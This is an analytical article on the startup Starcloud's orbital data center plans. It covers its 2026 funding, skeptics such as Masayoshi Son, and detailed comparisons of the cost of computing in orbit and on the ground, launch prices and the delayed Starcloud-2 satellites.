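NFX, which led the seed round, argues in an essay on space infrastructure that competing in the basic layers of AI now takes billions of dollars, which shuts out early-stage investors. Rockets, satellites and orbital computing are still open to them, but NFX says 2026 is "probably the last moment" to buy significant stakes. It expects launches to become cheap and routine, and several large companies to succeed in each part of the industry. It says Starcloud's idea seemed "borderline insane to the uninitiated" when it first backed the company.

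That essay is also marketing, since NFX owns part of Starcloud and of the rocket startup Stoke and gains if other investors agree with it. Investing before a market gets crowded makes money only if the market develops.

Johnston told Payload that Starcloud could easily have raised three times as much money at the same price, because investors who wanted a stake in orbital data centers had few options. "I mean, you can't back Google, you can't back Amazon," he said. However, SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public and had made orbital data centers a prominent part of its case to investors.

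Starcloud's experience in orbit also set it apart. Johnston told GeekWire that the company was "two years ahead" in data on how these chips perform there. This is plausible for data-center GPUs, but others were already computing in orbit. Quartz reports that in January 2026 Axiom Space deployed two computing nodes and Kepler Communications launched ten relay satellites with several GPUs each. Google plans to launch its two prototypes in early 2027, only about 15 months after Starcloud-1.

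### Early customers

Johnston told Sriram that Starcloud's main committed contracts were "for other spacecraft", particularly Earth observation and US military satellites. He said the company was still working with the largest cloud companies on binding offtake agreements, in which a buyer commits in advance to take a supplier's output. He expected to announce some within months.

He told Payload that computing for satellites makes financial sense at Falcon 9 launch prices, but that computing for customers on Earth does not "under any scenario, really". Starcloud's contracts were for computing for satellites, while most of the $170 million was going into a satellite to serve customers on Earth. The early sales make it less likely that Starcloud will run out of money before Starship is ready.

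The table separates what Starcloud had shown when it announced the round from what it expected.

| | Shown by 30 March 2026 | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | One, weighing 60 kg | Starcloud-2, 450 kg, in October 2026; then Starcloud-3, 3 tons |
| Computing | An H100 running in short bursts | Continuous operation at 8 kilowatts, then 200 |
| Cooling | A melting material in orbit; a pumped loop and radiator in vacuum chambers on the ground | The pumped loop and radiator working in orbit |
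| Customers | Radar analysis and military jobs, by Johnston's account; no published payments | Starcloud-2 earning more than it costs; contracts with cloud companies |
| Manufacturing | One small satellite, and a welded chassis for Starcloud-3 | Hundreds of satellites a month |
| Launch | A place on a shared Falcon 9 | Starship at about $500 per kilogram from 2028 or 2029 |

### Who disagreed

More than 100 venture capitalists turned Starcloud down before its seed round, and others did so after its demo day, according to Summify. A month after the March round, The Information reported that many people in the data center industry were still skeptical.

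Microsoft was a possible customer. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company might eventually consider satellites but that he wasn't "betting on that", according to GeekWire.

Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese technology group SoftBank, was the best-known investor to reject the idea. He told shareholders on 23 June 2026 that data centers in space had little merit, according to The Next Web's *Masayoshi Son dismisses Musk’s space data centres as an AI-race bet* (2026). He was answering Elon Musk, but the objection applies equally to Starcloud. The main advantage of orbit is cheaper electricity, which is a small part of a data center's cost, as Lee reported in *SoftBank's Son dismisses Musk’s idea for orbital data centres*. The Executive Brief's *Masayoshi Son questions Musk's orbital AI data centers, calling the economics upside-down* gives his figures as about 7 percent for electricity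 and 93 percent for chips and everything else, and says he expected orbit to add maintenance and networking costs.

If those figures are right, free electricity would save an operator 7 percent, even if launching the satellites cost nothing. The operator would lose the whole saving if its chips did 7 percent less work over their lives than the same chips on the ground.

Son's figures also help explain why data center owners worry so much about the power shortage. If electricity is only 7 percent of the cost, doubling its price raises the total by just 7 percent, while leaving the chips idle wastes most of the other 93 percent. Owners should be willing to pay far more than the usual price for power they can have soon, which favors gas turbines over satellites that won't fly until 2028 at the earliest. Son drew a similar conclusion and wanted to build as much as possible on Earth immediately.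 *Softbank CEO dismisses Elon Musk’s extraterrestrial data center idea* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying, "He who strikes first wins." Son has a stake in building on Earth, since he helped announce Stargate, a vast ground-based AI infrastructure project, in January 2025.

### Other rounds

The closest comparison to Starcloud is Aetherflux, a startup that wants to combine orbital computing with beaming power to Earth by infrared laser. Baiju Bhatt, a co-founder of the stock-trading app Robinhood, started it, and its backers include Index Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz. The Next Web reported in March that Aetherflux was raising money at a $2 billion valuation, nearly twice Starcloud's, although Quartz considered Starcloud the farthest along of the startups. The two businesses differ, but the gap suggests that investors were paying mostly for the size of the possible market rather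 than for hardware already in orbit.

Lonestar Data Holdings' $120 million agreement with Sidus Space is an order for six data storage satellites, not an investment in Lonestar. SpaceX and Google can pay for their projects out of much larger businesses.

### What would make the price fair

For a rough estimate of how successful Starcloud has to be, suppose an investor wants an average return of 20 percent a year for seven years, or 3.6 times the money, and assumes Starcloud will be worth nothing if it fails. Later investors will also dilute the March investors' stake, so the figures in the last column are based on a stake half as large.

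| Chance of success | Value needed in 2033 | Value needed if the stake shrinks by half |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $8 billion | $16 billion |
| 25% | $16 billion | $32 billion |
| 10% | $39 billion | $79 billion |

The market for computing for other satellites is probably too small to support values like these, so an investor has to believe that Starcloud will sell a great deal of computing to customers on Earth. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that companies would be spending nearly $1 trillion a year on orbital data centers within ten years. One percent of that would give Starcloud about $10 billion in annual sales, enough to justify a valuation in the tens of billions if it made a reasonable profit. If the market were a hundredth of that size, Starcloud would need all of it to reach the same sales.

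His forecasts for the next few years are much more modest. He told GeekWire that orbit would become the cheaper option in three to five years, but that even then less than 1 percent of new computing capacity would go there. Researchers at Forethought also think it very unlikely that the share will exceed 10 percent in the next few years. Jeff Bezos, whose company Blue Origin has its own plans for orbital data centers, expects the full move to space to take more than a decade.

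Timing therefore matters almost as much as the eventual size of the market. Quartz puts the current Falcon 9 price at about $2,700 per kilogram, higher than other estimates, and cites Citigroup analysts who think launch costs could fall to about $100 by 2040. If prices fell by the same percentage each year between those figures, they would reach Johnston's break-even price of $500 in about 2033, just as the investor in this example wanted to sell. Johnston expects Starship to reach that price in 2028 or 2029, which would leave four or five years to build a fleet. A steady decline may be too pessimistic because Starship could cut prices suddenly, but Starcloud also needs SpaceX, a competitor, to sell it those cheap launches.

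Investors can also make money without any of this happening, if someone else pays more for their shares. Axios (2026) reported that Starcloud raised another $250 million in August at a post-money valuation of $2.3 billion. By then, shares bought at the March valuation had gained up to 86 percent on paper, and the company had not launched another satellite.

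## Can computing in orbit cost less than on the ground?

In March 2026 Johnston said that Starcloud-3 would be the first orbital data center to match the cost of those on the ground. The American Bazaar, crediting TechCrunch, put that cost at "on the order of" $0.05 per kilowatt-hour of power, if commercial launches cost around $500 per kilogram. The Next Web gave the same numbers but called them prices instead of costs. Neither outlet explained what the 5 cents would cover.

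Five cents would be a good but not extraordinary price for electricity alone. US data centers suitable for AI pay 6 to 25 cents, according to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. Starcloud plans to sell cooling and connectivity along with the power, and to leave the chips to its customers. If the 5 cents covered power, cooling and connectivity, it would be a bargain, because on the ground the customer also has to pay for a building and its cooling.

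Starcloud used to promise much less than 5 cents. Its white paper gave 0.2 cents, and The Innovator's *Startup Of The Week* reported that Johnston expected to charge under half a cent from 2027. He also told GeekWire about a plan to supply 10 gigawatts at 3 cents for five years from 2032.

Johnston doesn't claim that any of these prices are possible with today's rockets. He said in March that Starcloud won't be "competitive on energy costs until Starship is flying frequently".

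### The launch bill

The cost of launch can be spread over all the electricity a satellite supplies during its life:

Launch cost per kilowatt-hour = launch price × mass per kilowatt ÷ hours of use

By Johnston's figures, Starcloud-3 should weigh 15 kg per kilowatt. At $500 per kilogram, launching one kilowatt would cost $7,500. Spread over five years of constant use, or 43,800 hours, that is about 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. This is more than three times the 5 cents, and it doesn't include building the satellite.

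The table shows how the result changes with the launch price, the satellite's life and its mass. The last column uses the 41 kg per kilowatt that Forethought's forecast implies.

| Launch price per kg | 15 kg/kW, 5 years | 15 kg/kW, 10 years | 41 kg/kW, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,360 (Falcon 9 list price) | $1.15 | $0.58 | $3.15 |
| $1,500 (a common estimate for today) | $0.51 | $0.26 | $1.40 |
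| $500 (Johnston's condition) | $0.17 | $0.09 | $0.47 |
| $200 | $0.07 | $0.03 | $0.19 |
| $100 | $0.03 | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| $50 | $0.02 | $0.01 | $0.05 |

At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a kilowatt brings in $2,190 over five years. That would cover launch if the price fell to $146 per kilogram or the satellite's mass fell to 4.4 kg per kilowatt. Without either change, the satellite would have to last 17 years. Smaller improvements could also combine to close the gap. At $300 per kilogram, 10 kg per kilowatt and a seven-year life, launch would cost just under 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, which would leave almost nothing to pay for the satellite.

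The 3-cent plan is even harder to reconcile with a launch price of $500 per kilogram. Johnston valued the plan at $13.1 billion, which is correct for 10 gigawatts running constantly for five years. But the plan would take 50,000 Starcloud-3 satellites, which would cost $75 billion to launch at that price. The launch price would have to be below $88 per kilogram for the sales to cover launch alone. Johnston may expect prices to fall that far by 2032, or the satellites to keep earning money long after the contract ends.

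### What a launch costs

According to Turyshev, SpaceX lists a Falcon 9 launch at $74 million for up to 22 tons, or $3,360 per kilogram if the customer fills the rocket. Forethought's estimate of roughly $1,500 is less than half that, and closer to the $1,800 that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give for the larger Falcon Heavy. Customers who share a rocket to launch small satellites usually pay more per kilogram. *Launch Cost per Kilogram to LEO*, an unsigned web page, gives current prices of $2,500 to $7,000, depending on the rocket and whether customers share it.

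Live in the Future reports a price of $90 million per commercial Starship flight, which is $600 per kilogram for a full load of 150 tons and $900 for 100 tons. Fifty Starcloud-3 satellites would weigh 150 tons. If Starcloud can fill the rocket, Johnston's $500 per kilogram is only about 17 percent below the reported price.

SpaceX's own costs could be far lower. Forethought assumes that each Starship costs $90 million to build and $5 million per flight to operate, and that the operating cost falls as SpaceX gains experience.

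| How often SpaceX uses each rocket | Payload | Cost to SpaceX per kg |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 200 tons | $475 |
| Booster 10 times, upper stage once | 180 tons | $228 |
| Both stages 10 times | 150 tons | $93 |
| Both stages 25 times | 150 tons | $51 |
| Both stages 100 times | 150 tons | $19 |

SpaceX has flown one Falcon booster 33 times, though about 15 flights is typical. As of early 2026 it had reused a Starship booster but not an upper stage, which has to survive a much hotter return from orbit. Even if SpaceX reused only the booster, it could charge $500 and keep more than half as profit.

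A working rocket alone would not get customers a much lower launch price. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that using every part ten times would bring SpaceX's cost to about $60 per kilogram. If SpaceX kept a 75 percent margin, their top estimate of its current margins, customers would pay nearly $250. At 15 kg per kilowatt, Starcloud would then pay about $2,700 more per kilowatt than SpaceX pays to launch its own satellites, which is more than the $2,190 that a kilowatt earns at 5 cents. Johnston acknowledged to SpaceNews that Starcloud will "have a higher cost base than SpaceX".

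Google's researchers also projected launch prices from SpaceX's history. SpaceX's price per kilogram has fallen by about 20 percent each time the total mass it has launched doubled. If this continued, the price would drop below $200 per kilogram by about 2035, but that would require an average of 180 Starship launches a year. With about 70 percent less mass launched, the price would fall to $300.

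### Comparing a satellite with a building

Starcloud's best defense is that a satellite replaces other infrastructure as well as a power station. Johnston told McKinsey that a data center in orbit needs no backup power, chillers, cooling towers or equipment to convert alternating current. He said infrastructure could therefore cost under $5 million per megawatt in orbit, compared with $12 million to $15 million on the ground in the United States.

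The $5 million can't include launch, which would cost $7.5 million at $500 per kilogram. Adding launch brings the total to $12.5 million, near the bottom of his range for the ground. The $500 break-even price probably comes from this comparison. It makes much more sense as the launch price at which orbit matches the cost of a whole building than as the price needed to reach 5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

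But Nishball and colleagues assume a facility on the ground lasts 15 years and a satellite launched now lasts five. So the table below includes a third of the ground facility's building cost, using the middle of Johnston's range. It also includes electricity at Nishball and colleagues' price of $0.087 per kilowatt-hour, assuming the chips draw 80 percent of full power and the rest of the site adds 35 percent.

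| Cost per kilowatt for five years, without chips | On the ground | In orbit at $500/kg |
|---|---|---|
| Building and equipment, or satellite | $4,500 | $5,000 |
| Launch | None | $7,500 |
| Electricity | $4,100 | None |
| Total | $8,600 | $12,500 |

On these figures, orbit breaks even at about $240 per kilogram. Adding interest raises that price, because the ground operator has to borrow for a building that takes 15 years to pay off. At the 10.3 percent cost of capital that Nishball and colleagues use for ground sites, it is about $325. If the satellite lasted ten years, orbit would be cheaper even at $500, but nobody could replace the chips, so customers would be using ten-year-old ones by the end.

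Johnston's figure for the ground is sound. Nishball and colleagues put a 30.5-kilowatt facility at $382,000, or $12,500 per kilowatt. His figure for orbit is much less certain. Nishball and colleagues estimate that the orbital equivalent, built in 2026, would cost $3.1 million, including $1.6 million for launch. The remaining $1.5 million is about $49,000 per kilowatt, roughly ten times Johnston's $5,000. To meet his figure, Starcloud would have to build each three-ton Starcloud-3 for $1 million, not counting the chips. Mass production can reduce costs a great deal, but Starcloud hasn't built a satellite of this kind yet.

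Chris Stott, who runs the orbital storage company Lonestar, argues that operating costs favor orbit even more. In Via Satellite's *Are Orbital Data Centers the Next Frontier of AI Infrastructure?* (2026), he says that running a modern data center for a year costs as much as building it, and that orbit could cut operating costs by up to 97 percent. His claim about yearly costs doesn't fit a data center full of GPUs. By Nishball and colleagues' figures, a year's operation costs about $29,000, which is 8 percent of the cost of the facility alone, or 2 percent of the cost of the facility and servers together.

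### Chips cost more than power

Chips and servers cost nearly the same in orbit as on the ground, where they make up most of the total cost. Nishball and colleagues calculated the hourly cost of an Nvidia B300, a recent data-center GPU, for systems deployed in 2026.

| Cost per GPU-hour | On the ground | In orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | $1.81 | $2.00 |
| Building, or satellite and launch | $0.36 | $6.29 |
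| Operation, including electricity | $0.21 | $0.36 |
| Total | $2.37 | $8.64 |
| Total including spares and downtime | $2.49 | $10.91 |

The hardware costs more per hour in orbit mainly because investors would want a 15 percent return on the riskier project instead of 10.3 percent.

The saving depends on what the 5 cents covers. Each B300, with its share of the server, draws about 1.9 kilowatts. If Starcloud supplied only the electricity at 5 cents, a customer would save about 8 cents per GPU-hour, or less than 4 percent of the cost on the ground. If the 5 cents also covered the building, the cooling and the staff, the saving would be 47 cents, or 20 percent.

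Failures could easily cancel a saving of that size. Nishball and colleagues assume 20 percent more GPUs in orbit as spares, and that radiation makes 5 percent of computing time unavailable. Even if the satellite, its launch and its operation were free, the chips would cost $2.53 per usable hour, slightly more than the $2.49 total on the ground. If investors also accepted the same return in both places, the chips would then cost $2.27, 9 percent less than the total on the ground. On these assumptions, cheaper rockets can't make computing in orbit much cheaper than on the ground unless the chips also become more reliable.

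Starcloud would avoid its largest expense if customers supplied the chips, which Johnston calls "by far the most expensive part". But customers would still count the cost of failed chips when comparing Starcloud's offer with a data center on Earth.

### What the independent studies found

Forethought compared the five-year costs of complete data centers, with $25.6 billion of chips and related hardware per gigawatt in every case. A ground site costs $37.6 billion on the grid, $36.8 billion with its own solar panels and gas backup, and $42.5 billion with solar panels and enough batteries to run without gas. An orbital data center would cost $48.2 billion at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, $35 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50. The two cheaper orbital cases also assume lighter servers, so lower launch prices explain only part of the savings. Even the cheapest orbital case costs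 only 18 percent less than the cheapest ground site, because chips and related hardware make up most of the cost of both.

Forethought estimates that solar power in orbit would cost the same as off-grid solar on the ground if launch prices fell to about $250 per kilogram, and less than any current energy source on Earth at about $50. For the whole data center to match the cost of one on the ground, launch prices would have to fall further than $250, to about $100. This is partly because Forethought adds 38 percent to the cost of everything except the chips, to account for the panels, radiators and launches wasted when chips fail.

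Differences in satellite mass per kilowatt explain part of the gap between Forethought's $100 per kilogram and Johnston's $500. At 41 kg per kilowatt, a price of $100 per kilogram makes launch cost $4,100 per kilowatt. Starcloud-3, at 15 kg per kilowatt, would cost the same to launch at about $270 per kilogram. Most of the remaining disagreement is about how cheaply Starcloud can build the satellite and how long it will last.

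Turyshev leaves out the chips and asks how much an operator can afford to pay for each kilogram of satellite, including both building and launching it:

(launch price + building cost per kg) × mass per kilowatt ≤ cost of ground infrastructure per kilowatt

He assumes that the satellite weighs 40 kg per kilowatt and that ground infrastructure costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. The operator can then spend at most $250 to $1,000 per kilogram on building and launch together, depending on the ground cost. At 15 kg per kilowatt, the limit would be about $670 to $2,700. Johnston's figures come to $833 per kilogram, which is within that limit except where ground infrastructure is cheapest.

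Turyshev treats the test as a minimum requirement, so passing it isn't enough. Every $1,000 per kilowatt spent on ground links or operations reduces the allowance for his 40 kg satellite by $25 per kilogram. If 10 percent of satellites fail each year, the cost of the computing they deliver over five years rises by 27 percent, and if 20 percent fail, it rises by 58 percent. He calculates a 93 percent increase if 10 percent fail each year and new chips on the ground also improve by 20 percent a year. Chips on the ground age too, but operators can install new ones in the same building.

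Links to the ground may cost little for a chatbot. At the 0.213 joules per token that Gaalema and colleagues estimate for Nvidia's Rubin chip, a kilowatt-hour produces about 17 million tokens, or roughly 70 megabytes of text. Turyshev's example of a communication-heavy workload exchanges 15 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour, more than 200 times as much. Video or large scientific files could therefore be expensive to process in orbit even if text is not.

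Google's paper makes a narrower comparison, between the cost of launch and the cost of electricity. At $200 per kilogram, launching a satellite like SpaceX's Starlink v2 mini would cost about $810 per kilowatt of power per year, spread over five years. US data centers spend $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt per year on electricity. The comparison leaves out the cost of the satellite, the building and the chips, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say it is not a full economic analysis. They estimated the satellite's power from the size of its solar panels, and the satellite carries no racks of GPUs or radiators to cool them. At $200 per kilogram, launch might no longer be prohibitively expensive, but computing in orbit could still cost more than on the ground.

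The consulting firm BCG estimated that computing in orbit costs 2.5 to 3 times as much as on the ground. It put the cost of one megawatt over 20 years, including chips, at $660 million to $750 million in orbit and $230 million to $300 million on the ground. These figures use today's launch price of about $1,500 per kilogram but assume that engineers have solved the main technical problems.

Launch makes up only about a fifth of the orbital cost in BCG's estimate, so orbit would still cost roughly twice as much as the ground if launches were free. GPUs make up about half, or some $350 million per megawatt, which is more than an entire ground data center costs over the same 20 years. GPU costs are probably this high because of failures, since BCG warns that a failure in orbit may force an operator to retire a whole satellite. If launch prices fell by 67 percent and satellites weighed half as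 much, orbit would cost 1.8 times as much as the ground with a 30 percent failure rate, and 1.5 times as much with a 10 percent rate. In BCG's most optimistic case, with larger satellites and a fully successful Starship, orbit would cost 1.1 times as much as the ground.

Nishball and colleagues' multiple for 2026 is higher, at 4.4, although they use a similar launch price. Their satellite weighs about 33 kg per kilowatt, compared with the 20 kg that BCG's launch bill implies, and they charge more for capital. They expect the premium to fall to about 30 percent by the early 2030s and disappear around 2040. That forecast assumes a launch price of about $250, ten-year satellite lifetimes from 2032, and solutions to radiation problems and GPU failures.

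Excluding chips can double the ratio of orbital to ground costs. The Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* (2026) gives $75 per watt in orbit and $17 on the ground before computing hardware, a ratio of about 4.5, and attributes most of the gap to launch. Adding the $32 per watt that Nishball and colleagues allow for servers would lower the ratio to 2.2. Futurum's analyst Brendan Burke argues that orbit will look better as chips become more expensive. Higher chip prices would shrink the ratio, but orbit would still cost $58 more per watt.

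| Source | What it compares | Launch price per kg | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Whole data center, 5 years | $50–250 | Parity at about $100 |
| Turyshev | Infrastructure without chips | Varies | Building plus launch must cost at most $250–1,000 per kg |
| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | Launch against electricity | $200 | Roughly equal |
| BCG | Whole data center, 20 years | $1,500 | Orbit costs 2.5–3 times as much |
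| Nishball and colleagues | One GPU-hour | $1,400–1,800 | Orbit costs 4.4 times as much |
| The Futurum Group | Infrastructure without chips | Not stated | Orbit costs about 4.5 times as much |

In all the studies, computing in orbit is far more expensive than on the ground at today's launch prices. The $100 to $325 range seems a better guide to the future break-even price than $500, but breaking even at $325 would require Starcloud to meet its own targets for mass and building cost. Bain & Company thinks orbital data centers could begin to scale up in the early 2030s, while James Mason of the satellite company Planet told Via Satellite that they were closer to a decade from competing with those on the ground.

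Some customers will pay the premium. Johnston told SpaceNews that Starcloud can charge 100 or 1,000 times as much per GPU-hour for some specialized work. BCG expects orbital data centers to take 10 to 15 percent of the AI data center market by 2040 without becoming cheaper, by serving governments, satellite owners and customers who can wait for their results. The last group is by far the largest, and BCG doesn't explain why being able to wait would make them willing to pay more.

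### Is speed worth the extra cost?

Starcloud's Johnston also said in March that developers would soon run out of places on Earth to build the power projects that data centers need, according to The Journal of Space Commerce's *Space Infrastructure Startup Raises $170 Million in Series A Round*. If he is right, a company might reasonably pay more for a data center in orbit because it could start using it sooner.

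Nishball and colleagues estimate that opening a 200-megawatt AI data center six months early is worth $400 million to $500 million, or $2,000 to $2,500 per kilowatt. In the five-year comparison above, orbit cost $3,900 more per kilowatt at a launch price of $500, so an orbital data center would have to open about ten months earlier than one on the ground to make up the difference.

At 2026 costs, computing in orbit can't compete with computing on the ground. The satellite and launch cost about $89,000 more per kilowatt than a ground facility. To make up the difference, an orbital data center would need a head start of about 20 years, which is four times the satellite's expected life.

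Developers that don't want to wait for a grid connection can also generate their own power on site. Nishball and colleagues put the cost of infrastructure at $12 million to $15 million per megawatt with a grid connection and $15 million to $20 million with on-site generators. Avoiding the wait therefore adds roughly $3 million to $5 million per megawatt, or $3,000 to $5,000 per kilowatt. That is close to the extra cost of orbit based on Johnston's figures, but companies can already buy generators, while Starcloud-3 has to wait for Starship. Elon Musk's xAI opened its Memphis site in 122 days, according to Forethought.

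Orbit might have a stronger advantage once the first satellites are working. Every new data center on the ground needs land and its own permits, and Forethought cites an estimate that local opposition had blocked or delayed $98 billion of US projects by mid-2025. A satellite operator could keep launching the same design under one license. But the current limit of 145 Starship launches a year would allow only about 0.5 gigawatts of new computing annually at the masses Forethought assumes, or 1.45 gigawatts if every rocket carried 50 Starcloud-3 satellites. Nishball and colleagues think data center capacity outside China could grow from 89 gigawatts in 2026 to as much as 338 in 2030, an average increase of more than 60 gigawatts a year.

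Nishball and colleagues also think that chips, not power, will limit AI for the next few years, because factories can't make enough advanced processors and memory. In that case, a company gains little by getting power early, since it may have no GPUs to connect. A chip shortage also makes spare GPUs harder to justify, and they expect an orbital data center to need 20 percent extra, compared with at most 5 percent on the ground.

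## Starcloud-2: the first commercial satellites, planned for 2026 and moved to 2027

Starcloud-2 is the first satellite that Starcloud designed for paying customers. When the company announced its $170 million round in March 2026, it planned to launch the satellite that October with 8 kilowatts of solar power. At 450 kg, Starcloud-2 would weigh 56 kg for each kilowatt its panels can generate. Starcloud-1 probably weighs at least 600 kg per kilowatt, more than ten times as much. Starcloud is aiming for 15 kg per kilowatt with Starcloud-3.

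### What the satellite would carry

Johnston told GeekWire in December 2025 that Starcloud-2 would have several H100s and one of Nvidia's newer B200s. A B200 has more than twice the memory of an H100, so it can run larger models, but it draws about a kilowatt and is harder to cool. By Turyshev's estimates of power losses, 8 kilowatts of new solar panels would leave about 5.5 kilowatts for computers, enough for four or five GPUs and their servers if nothing else on board needs power.

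Johnston also promised "on-premises hardware from one of the big hyperscalers", which turned out to be a server from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud company. Particle.news' *Starcloud Raises $170 Million at $1.1 Billion Valuation for Orbital Data Centers* identifies it as part of Outposts, a product line that AWS normally installs in customers' own buildings so they can run its cloud services there. A satellite operator that already analyzes its images on AWS could use much the same software in orbit.

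The satellite would also store data. In July 2025 Starcloud's website advertised backup storage and "premium sovereign cloud computing" for customers on the ground who want copies of critical data somewhere "fully independent of Earth". A backup in orbit would survive a fire or flood at a data center. But governments could still reach it, because a satellite stays under the jurisdiction of the country that registers it. A foreign customer that wants its data under its own country's control would gain little from an American satellite.

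The oddest payload is a bitcoin-mining computer. Miners earn new coins by guessing numbers until one produces a valid code for the next batch of transactions, and they use specialized chips called ASICs that can do nothing else. A one-kilowatt mining machine costs around $1,000, according to CoinMarketCap's *Starcloud Plans To Mine Bitcoin From Orbit This Year*, while data-center GPUs start at about $30,000. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, five years of electricity for either would cost $2,190, which is about twice the price of the mining machine but 7 percent of the price of the GPU. Free solar power therefore saves much more relative to the price of the hardware when mining, and a broken chip is a much smaller loss. Mining also needs almost no communication with the ground.

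Launch costs outweigh these advantages for now, so the miner on Starcloud-2 can only be a demonstration. Launching the 56 kg of satellite needed to power a one-kilowatt miner would cost about $366,000 at the $6,500 per kilogram that Bisnow reported for the company's first prototypes. Johnston told the magazine PCMag that mining could work at launch prices closer to $200 per kilogram, compared with $500 for GPUs, according to Live Bitcoin News' *Starcloud to Pioneer Bitcoin Mining in Space*. Mining is therefore the harder business, because launch prices would have to fall further. Johnston also acknowledged that the economics were shaky, because newer chips quickly make older ones unprofitable.

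The radiator is the part that matters most for Starcloud's later plans. The company calls it the largest commercial deployable radiator ever sent to space, which excludes the much larger ones on the International Space Station. Johnston told SpaceNews in the spring that, per watt of heat shed, it weighed about a tenth as much as the station's radiators and cost about a hundredth as much. Based on the station's figures, an 8-kilowatt radiator would then weigh about 60 kg and cost roughly $400,000 to $600,000.

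Those numbers would be impressive, but the radiator would still cost far too much for Starcloud-3. At the same cost per watt, a 200-kilowatt radiator would cost $10 million to $14 million, while Johnston's target for the whole satellite, excluding chips, is only about $1 million. Even if the radiator works perfectly, Starcloud will have to cut its cost by more than 90%.

### The move to 2027

In July 2025 Starcloud expected the satellite to be fully operational "by 2026". Three months later it planned to launch in late 2026, and by December it was aiming for October 2026. Advanced Television's *Starcloud wants 88,000 satellites* (2026) reported a 2027 launch in mid-March, but The Next Web still gave October when the company announced its funding on 30 March. As of 26 May, the launch was planned for January 2027 on a Falcon 9, according to SpaceNews' *Starcloud orders Starlink lasers for orbital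 data center network*. By August Starcloud had booked two of the 8-kilowatt satellites on rideshare flights in 2027. It doesn't appear to have announced exact dates or any further change by early December.

Starcloud does not appear to have given a reason for the delay. A lack of money is unlikely to be the cause, because Johnston said in December 2025, before the Series A, that the company could already pay for at least its next two launches. The radiator is a more likely cause, since it was still in testing in the spring. Rideshare customers also have to fit the rocket's schedule, and a satellite that misses one flight may wait months for the next.

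A three-month delay is minor for a satellite, and Starcloud-1 flew six months later than first planned. But the delay reduces Starcloud's lead, because Google's two prototypes are also due in orbit in early 2027. It also gives Starcloud less time to learn from Starcloud-2 before it has to settle the successor's design.

The list of hardware has become vaguer. *Starcloud raises $250M to build AI data centers in orbit* (Deutscher, 2026) mentions AI chips, storage equipment and a data backup module, but not the B200, the AWS server or the bitcoin miner. Starcloud doesn't seem to have announced removing any of them. It also hasn't said whether the second satellite is a copy of the first or how it will divide the payloads between them.

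Starcloud has said the satellite will fly in a sun-synchronous orbit, which keeps the same angle to the Sun all year. It may not be a dawn-dusk orbit, since many rideshare rockets go to sun-synchronous orbits that cross the equator in mid-morning. In a mid-morning orbit, the satellite would spend about a third of its time in the Earth's shadow, and 8 kilowatts of panels would supply only about 5 kilowatts on average. To offer the "24/7 access" Starcloud has advertised, it would need large batteries or have to run fewer GPUs at once.

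### Which customers have committed

The most detailed public agreement is with the cloud company Crusoe. Crusoe (2025) announced in October 2025 that it would run its cloud software on a dedicated module aboard the satellite. The agreement covers installing the software, but Crusoe only "plans to" sell computing to its own customers by early 2027, in "limited" amounts. It gave no price or number of GPUs. Starcloud-1 took five weeks from launch to its first announced results, so a January launch might leave Crusoe just enough time to meet that date.

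Crusoe is also the intended buyer in Johnston's plan to supply 10 gigawatts from 2032. Johnston called the deal a contract in December 2025 and "an enormous agreement" the following spring. In its announcement, Crusoe said only that the two companies have "aligned to power larger data centers in space" as computing there grows. The terms have not been published, so it is unclear whether Crusoe has to buy anything if Starcloud can deliver the power. The deal does not affect whether Starcloud-2 makes money.

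US government agencies will be among the customers for the two 2027 satellites, according to The Next Web. Johnston has said Starcloud is working with "various Department of Defense entities" on computing in orbit, but neither he nor the agencies have published a contract value. He also cites demand from Earth-observation companies, without naming one that has bought time on Starcloud-2. Capella hasn't announced a purchase, though it may be an obvious candidate because Starcloud-1 analyzed its radar images.

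Starcloud's March release lists AWS, Google Cloud and Nvidia as partners. AWS is providing hardware, but this doesn't mean it will pay for computing. The release doesn't describe what Google Cloud will do.

Johnston says the satellite will still pay for itself. In March he credited the hosted payloads, and in the spring interview he credited "the contracts we've signed to provide cloud and edge services", though he may have been describing the same deals. Edge services process data near where it is produced. Signed contracts are stronger evidence than forecasts, but Starcloud hasn't published the amounts or the conditions for payment, and customers often pay for space services only after the satellite works.

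Starcloud needs these specialized customers because ordinary GPU rates would recover little of its launch cost each year. An hour on a recent GPU costs about $2.50 on the ground, by Nishball and colleagues' figures. At that rate, five GPUs running constantly would earn about $110,000 a year, while launching 450 kg at $6,500 per kilogram would cost $2.9 million. If Starcloud could charge 100 times as much, as Johnston says it can for some work, the same GPUs would cover the launch cost in 98 days of continuous use. The satellite could therefore be profitable with its GPUs idle most of the time, as long as enough customers have jobs worth $250 per GPU-hour.

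### Getting data in and out

The Starcloud-2 satellites will be the company's first with laser links. In May 2026 Starcloud ordered more than 50 Starlink Mini Lasers from SpaceX, enough for two on each of at least 25 satellites. Neither company disclosed the price. Each terminal carries up to 25 gigabits per second at up to 4,000 km, and more over shorter distances. Johnston expects most of the terminals to go on Starcloud-3 satellites, since the two Starcloud-2 satellites launching in 2027 need only four.

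The terminals connect to SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which already pass internet traffic to one another by laser. A customer would send a job over the internet to a Starlink ground station, which would transmit it by radio to a Starlink satellite. Starlink satellites would relay the job by laser until one was close enough to pass it to Starcloud-2, and the answer would return the same way. Starcloud describes this as avoiding "bandwidth-constrained ground stations". The data would still travel by radio between Starlink and the ground, but Starcloud would no longer have to wait for its own satellite to pass over a station.

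Starcloud has told the FCC that its later constellation will use radio "strictly as a backup". The company also wants to connect to networks run by Amazon, Kepler and others, so that it doesn't depend entirely on SpaceX.

Suppose a customer wants to find ships in one minute of radar data. At Johnston's lower figure for a Capella satellite, 5 gigabytes per second, that is 300 gigabytes, or 2,400 gigabits. The transfer takes:

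2,400 gigabits ÷ 25 gigabits per second = 96 seconds

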